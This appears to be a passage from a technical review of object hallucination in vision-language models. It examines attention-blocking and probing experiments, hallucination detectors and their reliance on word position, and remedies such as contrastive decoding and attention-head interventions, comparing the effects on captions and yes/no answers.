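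Blocking the reply's access to the image gave an F1 of 0.4. The model still described the main subject but left out some details and invented others. For a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, it mentioned the cat and the sink but not the faucet, mouthwash or toothpaste. In another image, it described a man's white service cap as black.

The lost details seem to be ones the model normally takes from the image as it writes. Kaduri and colleagues examined 231 objects that appeared in the ordinary descriptions but not in the blocked ones. In up to 73% of cases, the model's attention in the middle layers peaked on the object, or within one visual token of it, as the model wrote the object's name in the ordinary description.

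With the block in place, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_I rose from 14.6% to 32.4%, while its CHAIR_S rose only from 52.2% to 62.4%. CHAIR_I measures the share of named objects that are false, so it would rise if the captions named fewer real objects, even without many new false ones. Its increase may therefore overstate how many false objects the block added.

Blocking the other route, so that the words "describe the image" couldn't attend to the image, had a more drastic effect. InternVL2 produced an apology for having no access to images, and F1 was zero. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same trends. Captions therefore need both routes, whereas short answers seem to need mainly the one through the question. The apology suggests that the words of the request normally carry a general signal that an image is present, and that the model doesn't attempt a description without it.

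*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) removed visual information more selectively, by replacing the image tokens at an object's location with an average token. The models then identified fewer objects correctly, but sometimes still named the missing object from its surroundings. Those answers were hallucinations produced by the experiment, since only the object's context remained as evidence.

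### Why naming the object matters

A yes/no question names the object, so the model can gather the visual evidence for a clock in its hidden state at the word "clock" before it begins to answer. It then needs to read only that state to reply. In a caption, the model has to identify what is on the wall when it reaches that part of the description.

Layer-by-layer blocking supports this account. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested four LLaVA models on six types of question. In the lower layers, general information from the whole image moved into the question text. In the middle layers, information from the regions that mattered for the answer moved into the question text. The higher layers passed the result on to the position that produces the answer.

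The experiments used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the results describe how models reach correct answers, not how hallucinations arise. The experiments also left out most groups of simple yes/no questions because the models did poorly on them. The only yes/no type included had questions such as whether there were any women or men running.

A model can't store the answer to every possible question while processing a caption request. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process an image with the words "describe the image" and then asked it whether certain objects were there. Its accuracy was 98.3% when it had access to the whole image, but 56.7%, little better than guessing, when the new question's tokens could attend only to the stored states of those three words. Also giving them access to the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention raised accuracy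 to 91.7%. The model had evidently stored a rough summary of the scene in the generic request, which was enough to start a description but not to check for a particular object.

### What the model can do and what it normally does

If an answer survives a block, the model may have switched to a route that it doesn't normally use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore replaced internal states instead of blocking attention. They gave a model two images with the same question but different answers, such as a cat and a dog. While the model processed the cat, they inserted states from its processing of the dog and measured how far the answer moved:

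restoration = [p(dog | cat image, inserted states) − p(dog | cat image)] ÷ [p(dog | dog image) − p(dog | cat image)]

If "dog" has a probability of 2% for the cat image, 92% for the dog image and 47% after the replacement, restoration is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. A replacement that has no effect scores 0.

One test replaced the states of every text token except the last, in every layer, so the text carried information from one photograph and the visual tokens from the other. The table shows whether Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the text or the visual tokens.

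| Task | Pairs | Followed the visual tokens | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Naming an object used the direct route even though the answer was a single word, so length alone can't explain the difference between captions and yes/no answers. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text states began to influence naming substantially. This result fits the account above, because a yes/no question also puts the candidate object into the prompt, but Salazar and colleagues didn't test yes/no questions.

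It may also resolve a conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found the route through the question in every question type they tried. Three of their six types offered options, as in "wood or metal?". Alternatively, their blocks may have caused the models to switch routes. Salazar and colleagues found that when the direct route was disrupted, models could still do the task by falling back on the question text. They replicated their main findings in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and versions of Qwen3-VL with up to 32 billion parameters.

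For POPE, this means that the two blocks aren't equally informative. Correct answers without direct access show only that the route through the question is sufficient. When the question text has no access, the models fall to guessing, which is stronger evidence because they evidently couldn't compensate. But no model was trained on question text cut off from its image, so the block may also have put the models into a state they couldn't handle. InternVL2's apologies are an example of such a reaction.

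Putting the question before the image is a gentler test. The question's words then can't take in anything from the image, so no artificial block is needed. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tried this on NaturalBench, which counts a group of questions as correct only if the model gets all of them right. Qwen3-VL-8B's share of correct groups fell from 35.1% to 27.0%, a clear loss but far from a collapse. The comparison isn't exact, because in this order the visual tokens can attend to the question, which gives the model a route it otherwise lacks. Still, the result suggests that part of the collapse on POPE comes from the block itself.

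### When the reply replaces the image

When a model writes a longer reply, it can draw evidence for its answer from the text it has already written. Osaka and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to reason in up to 120 words before giving the count. Blocking the reply's access to the image now reduced accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall when the model received the same instruction but had to begin with its answer, so the instruction to reason wasn't the cause. The model needed access to the image while describing it, as it does when writing a caption.

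This need decreased as the reply went on. In computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, blocking access after 32 tokens reduced accuracy by about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and after 64 tokens the loss was small. The loss disappeared when the model received a text listing the shapes and their colours, but not when the text left out the colours, which the model needed for its count.

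Osaka and colleagues then replaced the image's stored states partway through a reply with those from a picture in which some shapes had a different colour, so that the correct count was different. The model's answers moved towards the new picture's count if the replacement came before it had written down the relevant colours, but they found no such shift if it came afterwards. Replacing the states leaves attention intact, so this result is harder to dismiss as damage caused by blocking attention. However, they showed this in only one model and one kind of artificial scene, and the model might have settled on its count by the time it had written the colours.

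If captions work the same way, a model that has mentioned a clock relies partly on that mention when it writes the rest of the caption, and the bare wall in the image has less influence. This would help explain the strong effect of planted descriptions that Zhong and colleagues observed.

### Different heads for different formats

Qian and colleagues also looked for the individual heads involved in hallucination. Their text-to-text score starts with how much a head raises the log-probability of a token r:

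g(r) = log p(r | h + H) − log p(r | h)

Here h is the state before the layer, and H is what the head adds to it. The score compares this effect for correct and hallucinated tokens:

text-to-text score = mean g(correct) − mean g(hallucinated)

The tokens are the right and wrong answers in a yes/no question, or the words for real and hallucinated objects in a caption. If a head raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 60% and lowers the wrong one from 50% to 40%, it scores log(1.2) − log(0.8), or about 0.41. A negative score means the head promotes hallucination.

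The image-to-text score uses attention at the first mention of each object:

image-to-text score = mean attention to the object's region, if present − mean attention to the whole image, if absent

A head that gives 30% of its attention to the region of a real clock and 10% to the image when there is no clock scores 0.20. The second term is questionable because it penalises a head for attending to the wall, which the model has to do to determine that no clock is there. Qian and colleagues dropped this term for Qwen-VL-Chat, since the model's heads spread some attention over most of the image anyway.

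They then ranked all heads by their text-to-text score on several datasets. The table shows how strongly each ranking correlates with the one from POPE's adversarial questions about COCO images.

| Compared dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random yes/no questions, COCO | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial yes/no questions, GQA images | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Multiple-choice questions, COCO | 0.12 | 0.05 |

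The photographs mattered much less than the format. The high correlations between yes/no datasets also show that the score is fairly reliable, so noise alone can't explain the low correlations for multiple choice. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation with captions was −0.01.

These results fit the idea that models learn a separate way of answering for each format, but they don't show that the models gather visual evidence differently. A multiple-choice answer is a letter, and there is no obvious reason why a head that makes "No" more likely should also make "C" more likely. The score may mostly identify the heads that turn a finished judgement into the required word. The score's name is also misleading, because H includes information from the image as well as the text.

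The image-to-text scores bear more directly on how the models gather evidence. Qian and colleagues named some objects in the prompt and asked for a caption about the others, then scored the heads separately for the prompt and the caption. In both models, the two rankings were largely unrelated, although the top heads in each attended to the image more than the average head did. Different heads thus seem to carry image information to words in the question and to words in the reply. One set could miss a bare wall while the other detected it, so the model could contradict itself even though it encoded the image only once.

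### Does attention show what the model relies on?

Measuring attention is easier than blocking it, and it seems to give the same picture. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, define two ratios for each token that a model generates:

textual attention ratio = total attention to the user's text

visual attention ratio = total attention to the image

They measured both in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat on COCO images. A model's attention leaned towards the image and away from the request when its caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and towards the question when it gave a wrong yes/no answer. In LLaVA-1.5, attention was more evenly balanced for tokens without hallucinations. They conclude that both kinds of hallucination come from neglecting one of the two inputs, which for generative hallucinations is the text.

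That is the opposite of the usual view that captions go wrong because language priors override the image. But the comparison doesn't separate hallucination from format. A yes/no question contains the crucial word, so even a correct answer should attend to it, while the word "clock" in a caption follows a request that contains nothing specific. Showing that the imbalance causes errors would require comparing wrong answers with right ones, and false caption words with true ones, but the published comparison for LLaVA-1.5 puts all the non-hallucinated tokens in one group.

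Zheng and Zhang's own intervention also casts doubt on their explanation. Increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions almost as much as increasing attention to the text did. If too much attention to the image caused the false objects in captions, increasing it should have made the captions worse.

### Separating the two parts of a head

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, explain why attention is a poor measure of influence. An attention weight determines how much of a token's content a head passes on, but that content may push the reply either way or have no effect. Large contributions from different parts of an image can also cancel out.

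The attention weights also have a fixed total, so each token's share depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose the exponentiated scores add up to 1 for the image and 4 for the text, so that the image gets 20% of the attention. If the text's total falls to 2, the image's share rises to 33%, even though the image's total is still 1.

They therefore split the output of each head into the part that comes from the visual tokens and the part that comes from the text, which together add up exactly to the whole. The effect of each part is the change in a decision score ℓ when it is switched off:

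Δ_image = ℓ(both parts) − ℓ(text part only)

Δ_text = ℓ(both parts) − ℓ(image part only)

For a yes/no question, ℓ is log p("Yes") − log p("No"). For a caption, it is the log-probability of the current token. Suppose a model is asked about a mouse that isn't there, and ℓ is 1.0. Removing one head's image part would raise ℓ to 1.4, and removing its text part would lower it to 0.2. Then Δ_image is −0.4 and Δ_text is 0.8, so the image part pushes towards "No" and the text part pushes more strongly towards "Yes". The image part accounts for 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third, of the head's total influence. Cheng and colleagues call this fraction the Visual Reliance Index.

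Testing every head this way would take far too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients, which show how a small change in a head's output would change ℓ. When LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "Yes" to a question, its attention to the image was nearly the same throughout the middle layers, but the index varied considerably, so measuring attention alone would not have revealed these differences.

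Cheng and colleagues regard heads like the one in the example, where the text supports a token and the image opposes it, as the hallmark of hallucination. Weakening the text part of such heads reduced errors in both captions and yes/no answers. But weakening it only in heads where the image supports the token and the text opposes it helped almost as much, so the benefit doesn't confirm that the first kind of conflict is the main cause of hallucination. The researchers also don't expect the method to correct errors that the text and image parts both support. These may include many of the false objects that a model both describes in captions and affirms in yes/no answers.

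Treating the text part as a language prior is also problematic because the split depends on where a head reads, not where the information came from. According to the blocking experiments, the word "clock" in a question already contains visual evidence by the time the model answers. Both the attention ratios and the Visual Reliance Index will count an answer that relies on this word as driven by text, even if the answer reflects the image correctly. If the model reads a caption word directly from the image, they will count it as visual, even if the model has mistaken a round plate for a clock.

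## Reading object presence from a model's internal states

Attention shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not what information it gets from them. Researchers can also use the internal states of a model such as LLaVA-1.5 to infer whether there is a clock on the wall, then compare the result with the model's caption and its yes/no answer. If the caption mentioned a clock, the answer was "no", and the internal states clearly indicated no clock, then the answer would match the model's own information and the caption would not. However, these readings sometimes disagree with both the caption and the answer.

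### Two ways to read a state

A linear probe is a formula with adjustable weights. To build one for clocks, a researcher collects a model's states for photographs with and without a clock, and then adjusts the weights w and the constant b until

p(clock | h) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is high for the photographs with a clock and low for the others. Here h is a state, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. With only two numbers, let w be (1.5, 0.5) and b be −1. The state (2, −1) then gives w·h + b = 1.5 and a probability of 82%, while the state (0, 0.4) gives −0.8 and 31%.

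The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts only its last state into word probabilities, using a matrix W with one row for each word or part of a word. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier state, including those at image positions, where the model never writes anything:

p(word | h) = softmax(W h)

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, just as it turns attention scores into attention weights. If the vocabulary contained only "plate", "wall" and "clock", and a round patch of the image gave them scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

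A probe can learn any pattern that separates its training examples, even one the model doesn't use. The lens detects only information that W already converts into the right word, so a poor reading doesn't mean the information is missing.

### When the states do better than the answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object in each of 500 COCO training photographs with a black rectangle and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "No" for only 49% of the covered objects, though it had answered "Yes" for 95% of them when they were visible. Larger models weren't always better. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL correctly answered "No" for 94% of the covered objects, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so for 64%.

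To find out where LLaVA-1.5-7B goes wrong, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to detect dogs from the model's internal states, averaged over either the image positions or the text positions. They trained the probes on 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and tested them on 177 photographs in which they had covered the dog. At the image positions, the probes' accuracy fell from 100% to 94.9% with depth in the language model, which is at most 9 errors. The model's own answers were right 80.8% of the time, which is 34 errors. The researchers conclude that the states contain the right information but the output layer, the matrix W, fails to turn it into the right answer.

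The comparison favours the probes, however, because none of the 177 test photographs shows a dog, so a probe that never detected one would score 100%. The probes may have had better evidence than the model, or just a stricter threshold. Including photographs with visible dogs in the same test would distinguish these explanations by allowing a comparison of d′, which measures sensitivity separately from the threshold.

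The result also doesn't show that the output layer loses the information. W receives only the state at the last position, whereas the probes averaged over many positions, so the information could be lost before it reaches W. In one caption experiment, the output layer gave "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than other absent objects when the picture contained a remote control, but this learned association could already be in the state that W receives.

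What a probe detects also depends on its labels. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, had LLaVA describe COCO images and trained a probe with the objects the model mentioned as labels. Such a probe estimates what the model asserts, while the dog probe estimates what the photograph shows. If the model hallucinates a clock, the first kind of probe should output "present" and the second kind "absent", a difference that is hidden when either output is called the model's "belief".

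### Errors that begin in the image encoder

If the encoder loses an object, no later state can recover it from the image, and a model that still describes the object or answers about it correctly must have guessed from context. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses by comparing models with different encoders. Each of the roughly 10,000 items in their test has an image, a correct description and a copy of that description in which GPT-4o-mini inserted one error. A model fails an item if it assigns the false description a higher probability than the correct one.

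The errors depended on the encoder. Models with CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and is also LLaVA-1.5's encoder, were better at judging whether an object was present. Models with DINOv2, which specialises in visual detail, were better at identifying colours and actions. Models with an encoder trained to recognise text made fewer errors about text in images.

These results show that the encoder influences which mistakes a model makes, but they don't show how many object hallucinations begin there. The share may be small for LLaVA-1.5's yes/no errors, since *NoLan* found that its encoder could still tell present from absent objects in cases where the full model had hallucinated. Supplying more visual information doesn't always help. When Wang, Li and colleagues simply added or joined the outputs of several encoders, the models often did worse than with a single one.

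An encoder error would also change which reply matches the model's visual information. If the encoder had made a round plate indistinguishable from a clock, the false caption would be consistent with that information, and the "No" would be right by luck or bias.

### The state at the object's name

In a caption, the obvious place to look is the object's own name. Wang and Lai trained a probe on the state at the first token of each name, just after the model has chosen the word. They didn't give it correct labels. Instead, they ranked all mentions by four warning signs:

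- The state hardly changes when a grey image replaces the photograph.
- The state is unlike those at object names in other captions.
- The visual content of the states has faded since the caption began.
- Just before the name, the logit lens spreads its probability over many words.

The probe then learned to separate the most suspicious eighth of the mentions from the least suspicious half. The table compares the probe with the model's yes/no answers about the same objects. The score is AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random absent object as more suspicious than a random present one.

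| Model and images | Probe | Yes/no question | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The yes/no question did better than the label-free probe in all four tests. A probe trained with correct labels might well match it, since on other images the label-free probe reached only 90% to 94% of the labeled probe's score. Both kinds of probe worked best around the middle of the language model.

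The internal states contain some information that the yes/no answer doesn't reflect. Of the false objects that models reaffirmed when asked, 68% to 82% were among the 35% of mentions that the probe scored as most suspicious, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that models affirmed. So for many double hallucinations, the internal state is evidence against both the caption and the answer. The practical gain is small, though. With the same number of rejections, adding the probe let through 22 fewer false objects than the question alone, across four models and 1,000 COCO images.

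The useful warning signs of hallucination also vary between models. On COCO, fading visual content predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5 but 0.51, about chance, in Qwen3-VL. Unusual internal states had an AUROC of 0.53 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 in Qwen3-VL.

### Detectors that follow the word's position

A state at an object's name can also encode how far into the caption the name appears. Since false objects tend to come late, a detector could work fairly well without using the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, tests for this weakness in seven detectors that need no training on labelled examples. The table gives their average AUROC over six models, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 5,000 images from each of two collections.

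| Detector | What it measures | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the word was | 70.3% | 63.9% |
| Entropy | How widely the probability was spread over possible words | 71.9% | 64.4% |
| Internal Confidence | The word's highest logit-lens probability at any image position | 76.2% | 66.9% |
| Contextual Lens | The closest match between the word's state and an image position | 73.2% | 61.8% |
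| GLSim | Similarity to the best-matching image positions and to the end of the prompt | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 81.3% | 70.1% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 81.2% | 68.6% |
| Position alone | How many tokens into the caption the word appears | 79.7% | 66.0% |

On COCO, counting tokens worked about as well as the best internal signals. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it reached 83%, compared with the 71% that Zheng and colleagues found for position. One likely reason is that this study counts only the first mention of each object, so late repetitions of real objects don't obscure the pattern.

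A correlation with position doesn't prove that a detector relies on position, so the researchers changed the position directly. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they either deleted all the preceding sentences or replaced them with filler unrelated to the image. Both changes remove the earlier content, but only deletion moves the object towards the start. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the resulting fall in scores for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image positions. Dependence on position was weaker in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

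In another test, the researchers kept the captions but replaced every image with plain grey. A detector that relies on visual evidence should then fail. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to about chance, and the two similarity measures ended only slightly above it. The accuracy of SVAR and PAS hardly changed in the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so they had used little information from the image to detect hallucinations there. Both lost accuracy in Qwen3-VL.

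The detectors that read internal states clearly beat the two output-based measures on hallucinations that the model would also produce with a blank image, but not on hallucinations that depended on the image.

The measures failed most when the researchers asked for the smallest and least obvious things first, which made false objects appear much earlier in the captions. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS then performed close to chance, even on objects that also appeared in the ordinary captions. Internal Confidence and the similarity measures were less affected. Scores dropped less for the newer models. Asking for the most obvious objects first barely changed the average scores.

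The move to Objects365 lowered every score. The position baseline lost 14 points, PAS 13 and SVAR 11, compared with 8 for GLSim and 6 for negative log-likelihood. Each detector had separate settings for each dataset, such as which layers to read, so a detector used on a new dataset without adjustment might lose more. On COCO, the position baseline remained competitive in Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, at 78% and 76%.

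The signals still provide information beyond position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined position with all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 89%, 6 points higher than with position alone. The improvement came from the similarity measures, Internal Confidence and the output probabilities, while SVAR and PAS added almost nothing.

These findings strengthen the case for the yes/no question. Wang and Lai asked it without showing the caption, so its AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 can't depend on the word's position in the caption. Their probe could have used position, which may partly explain its success with double hallucinations. *HaloProbe* (2026) separates "external" features (position and repetition) from "internal" ones (attention and confidence).

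### Misleading shapes and expected objects

The logit lens can also help sort hallucinations by cause. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B as it described 500 COCO images, focusing on layers 20 to 27, where the model attends most to the image while naming objects. In these layers, it attended to the image about equally whether the object it named was real or hallucinated. This is consistent with SVAR's good score on LLaVA-1.5, because SVAR uses layers 5 to 18 and depends heavily on position.

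The places the model attended to differed in content between real and hallucinated objects. For each object word, the researchers took the three image positions with the most attention and used the lens to find the most probable word at each. They counted the object as hallucinated if none of the three words was close to it in meaning. At a real suitcase, the lens produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug" (for luggage). At a blurry patch that the caption called a cell phone, it produced nothing similar. This check flagged 80% of the hallucinated objects, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR. The comparison doesn't include a check based on position alone.

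They then masked the attended regions and had the model describe the image again. If the false object disappeared from the description, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty, as with a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. If the object stayed and attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the error to a contextual prior, as with a microwave reported in a kitchen that has none. In these cases, the lens often named objects that really were in the attended regions. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as a contextual prior.

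The 2:1 ratio probably overstates the role of misleading shapes. Zheng and colleagues found that many false objects are unstable when the prompt varies, so any change to the image could make one disappear. Masking a random region of the same size would show how often this happens. An object that survives the original masking isn't necessarily due to a prior, since another region may also suggest it.

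The lens check also cannot detect errors made by the encoder. If the encoder represented a plate as a clock, the lens would produce "clock" at the plate, and the check would accept the caption. The 20% of false objects that the check missed may include the clearest cases of misperception.

If this distinction is right, visual-uncertainty hallucinations should often get a "Yes" when the model is asked about the object, because the misleading shape is still in the image. Contextual ones should more often get a "No", because the question comes without the caption that made the object likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues studied only captions, but the same 500 images could be used to test these predictions.

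### From yes/no questions to captions

If a model represents an object's presence differently when it writes captions than when it answers yes/no questions, a probe trained on one format should work poorly on the other. None of the studies above reports this test.

In a model like LLaVA-1.5, probing the image positions wouldn't help explain why a caption and a yes/no answer disagree, because the states at those positions don't depend on the request and the probe gives the same result for both. InstructBLIP is different because it takes the request into account when it processes the image.

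A useful experiment would read the model's state at later positions. One could train a clock probe on the state at the end of "Is there a clock in the image?", using labels for whether the image contains a clock, and then apply it to captions just before the word "clock". One could also train on captions and test on questions. If the caption omits an object, such as the traffic light, one could read the state at the end of each sentence.

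The two positions differ in many ways unrelated to clocks, so all the caption states might fall on one side of the probe's threshold. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the probe's scores. Suppose the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on new questions. An AUROC of 0.93 on captions would suggest that both formats represent clocks in much the same way. An AUROC of 0.55 would suggest that they don't, but only if a probe trained on captions does well at the caption position. Otherwise, the information may be missing there.

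The contradictions would be the most interesting cases to probe. If the question-trained probe gives "absent" just before LLaVA-1.5 writes its false "clock", the model had the right information available but didn't use it. If the probe gives "present", the request or the preceding text had already changed the model's internal state.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

All of these probes face Belinkov's objection that a fact can be readable from a model's internal states without affecting its reply. Researchers have two standard responses, which solve different problems.

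Control tasks test whether a probe is accurate because it detects object presence. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, for example by marking every mention of "handbag" as false and every mention of "cup" as true, whatever the images show. If the probe reaches 85% on these labels and 90% on the real ones, most of its accuracy could come from recognising the word. Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect, such as a photograph before and after someone removes a clock, serve a similar purpose. *Mirage Probes* uses such pairs to keep superficial differences from masking the feature of interest. Even a probe that passes these tests may detect information that the model never uses.

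Steering tests whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the state while the model is running, h′ = h + αw, and checks how the reply changes. In the two-number example, adding w once to the state (0, 0.4) gives (1.5, 0.9) and raises the probe's probability from 31% to 85%. The arithmetic guarantees that increase, so steering gives evidence of use only if the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes" or to write "clock", and an equally large push in a random direction has less effect.

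A strong push can produce a state that the model would never reach by itself, so it shows what the direction can do, not what it normally does. Removing the direction is a more careful test:

h′ = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) w

This turns (2, −1) into (0.5, −1.5), for which w·h′ is zero, so the probe gives the same result whether or not there is a clock. If the model's reply also changes, the model was using the information that the probe reads. If the reply stays the same, the model may have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

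In experiments by Salazar and colleagues and by Osaka and colleagues, replacing models' visual states with states from another picture changed the replies, which shows that the models use these states. But a whole state contains everything about the picture at that point, not only whether there is a clock. Steering along one probe's direction in both formats would be a more specific test. If it changed the answer to the clock question but not the caption, the two replies would depend on different information, even though one probe could read the clock in both.

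## Training or decoding changes that move one behaviour and not the other

Remedies for hallucination also test whether the generative and discriminative kinds share a cause, though less precisely than steering does. If they do, a change that removes that cause should reduce both. But a remedy can also help both tasks for separate reasons, or improve a score without reducing hallucination.

### Four changes to LLaVA-1.5

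Qian and colleagues compared methods that leave the model's training alone and change how it computes or chooses each token. One of them, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice per token, once with the image and once with a distorted copy, and combines the two scores for each word:

final score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the distorted copy

Suppose α is 1 and the model is describing a kitchen wall. With the real image, "clock" scores 2.0 and "window" 1.8. With the distorted copy, "clock" scores 2.5 and "window" 1.0. Doubling each real-image score and subtracting the distorted-image score gives 1.5 for "clock" and 2.6 for "window", so the model writes "window". The reasoning is that a word that stays likely without a clear image probably comes from the language prior.

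The other three methods change attention. PAI strengthens the reply's attention to the image, and AD-HH weakens attention heads that rely mostly on text. AllPath, from Qian and colleagues, switches off the heads that most promote hallucination and doubles the output of the most helpful ones. The POPE and multiple-choice columns give accuracy in percent on random objects. In each multiple-choice question, the model picks which of four objects is in the image, or which one isn't.

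| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | Multiple choice | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.1 | 72.8 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| VCD | 86.3 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 16.1 |
| AD-HH | 85.0 | 78.5 | 33.2 | 7.5 |
| PAI | 86.4 | 78.0 | 28.8 | 7.9 |
| AllPath | 87.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 |

At face value, VCD improved yes/no answers but made captions worse, while AD-HH improved captions and left yes/no answers unchanged. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence for separate causes than either result alone, because it rules out one task being harder to improve as the explanation.

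However, the VCD half of the pattern is doubtful. From the published accuracy and F1 scores, we can calculate how often the model said yes when an object was present and when it was absent. The table gives these rates for POPE's adversarial questions and includes two partial versions of AllPath.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76% | 15% |
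| VCD | 79% | 16% |
| AD-HH | 76% | 14% |
| PAI | 77% | 12% |
| AllPath | 79% | 13% |
| AllPath, image heads only | 79% | 16% |
| AllPath, text heads only | 76% | 11% |

VCD's gain came from answering yes for more of the objects that were present. VCD didn't reduce discriminative hallucination on these questions or on the random ones, where the rate stayed at about 6%.

Even this gain may have little to do with the image. Qian and colleagues sampled the yes/no answers at a temperature of 1 but always took the most probable token in captions. If the distorted copy favours neither answer, VCD with an α of 1 doubles the log-odds, so a "Yes" with a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) rises to 94% (16 to 1). The model then picks its less probable answer less often, with no extra information. In this test, LLaVA-1.5's F1 over the three POPE sets averaged 82.0 without VCD and 83.2 with it, but Chen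 and colleagues measured 85.9 without any remedy. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists an F1 of 84.5 for VCD and 85.9 for the unmodified model.

The AD-HH result is firmer, since CHAIR_S fell by 19 points. But AD-HH also raised multiple-choice accuracy by almost six points, so its effects separate yes/no questions from the other two formats rather than free text from closed questions. This fits the earlier finding that different heads matter for different formats.

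AllPath improved both captions and yes/no answers, but this isn't evidence of a common cause, because Qian and colleagues used a different intervention for each format. They chose the attention heads separately and switched off 20 for short answers and 40 for captions. The yes/no version also has two distinct effects. Doubling the output of only the heads that attend to relevant parts of the image made the model say "Yes" more often for both present and absent objects. Adjusting only the heads chosen for their effect on the answer reduced false "Yes" answers.

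In newer models, AllPath raised accuracy while increasing discriminative hallucination. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 85.5% to 86.6%. Judging by the scores, it answered "Yes" for 84% of present objects, up from 76%, but also for 11% of absent objects, up from 5%. The 72-billion-parameter version went from answering "Yes" for 5% of absent objects to 14%. Sensitivity (d′) fell slightly in both models, so the method mainly made them more likely to answer "Yes" whether or not the object was present.

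### Fewer errors or fewer words?

Kaul and colleagues point out that CHAIR ignores omissions, so a model could get a perfect score by naming one real object in one image and describing every other image as "A natural scene".

For Qwen-VL-Chat, Qian and colleagues also report caption length and an F1 score for the objects mentioned. The third column below gives the CHAIR_S expected from the change in length alone, and the last is an estimate from F1 and CHAIR_I.

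| Qwen-VL-Chat | CHAIR_S | Expected from length | Mean length | Present objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.4 | – | 98.1 | 68% |
| VCD | 46.0 | 44 | 100.8 | 69% |
| PAI | 17.2 | 19 | 36.8 | 57% |
| AllPath | 34.2 | 41 | 91.0 | 67% |

Shorter captions can account for nearly all of PAI's improvement in CHAIR_S but only about a quarter of AllPath's. AllPath's captions also kept almost all of the real objects. VCD's effect on captions was ambiguous here, because CHAIR_S rose but CHAIR_I fell from 13.5 to 12.9.

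No caption lengths are available for LLaVA-1.5. AllPath raised the model's F1 for captioned objects by 2.6 points, so that improvement can't come only from leaving objects out. The improvement from AD-HH still might, which weakens the stronger half of the evidence that captioning and yes/no answering can change separately.

### Training on captions alone

Preference training changes the model itself. Researchers give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust it to favour the first. Most of the studies below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

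loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺) ÷ p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) ÷ p₀(y⁻))])

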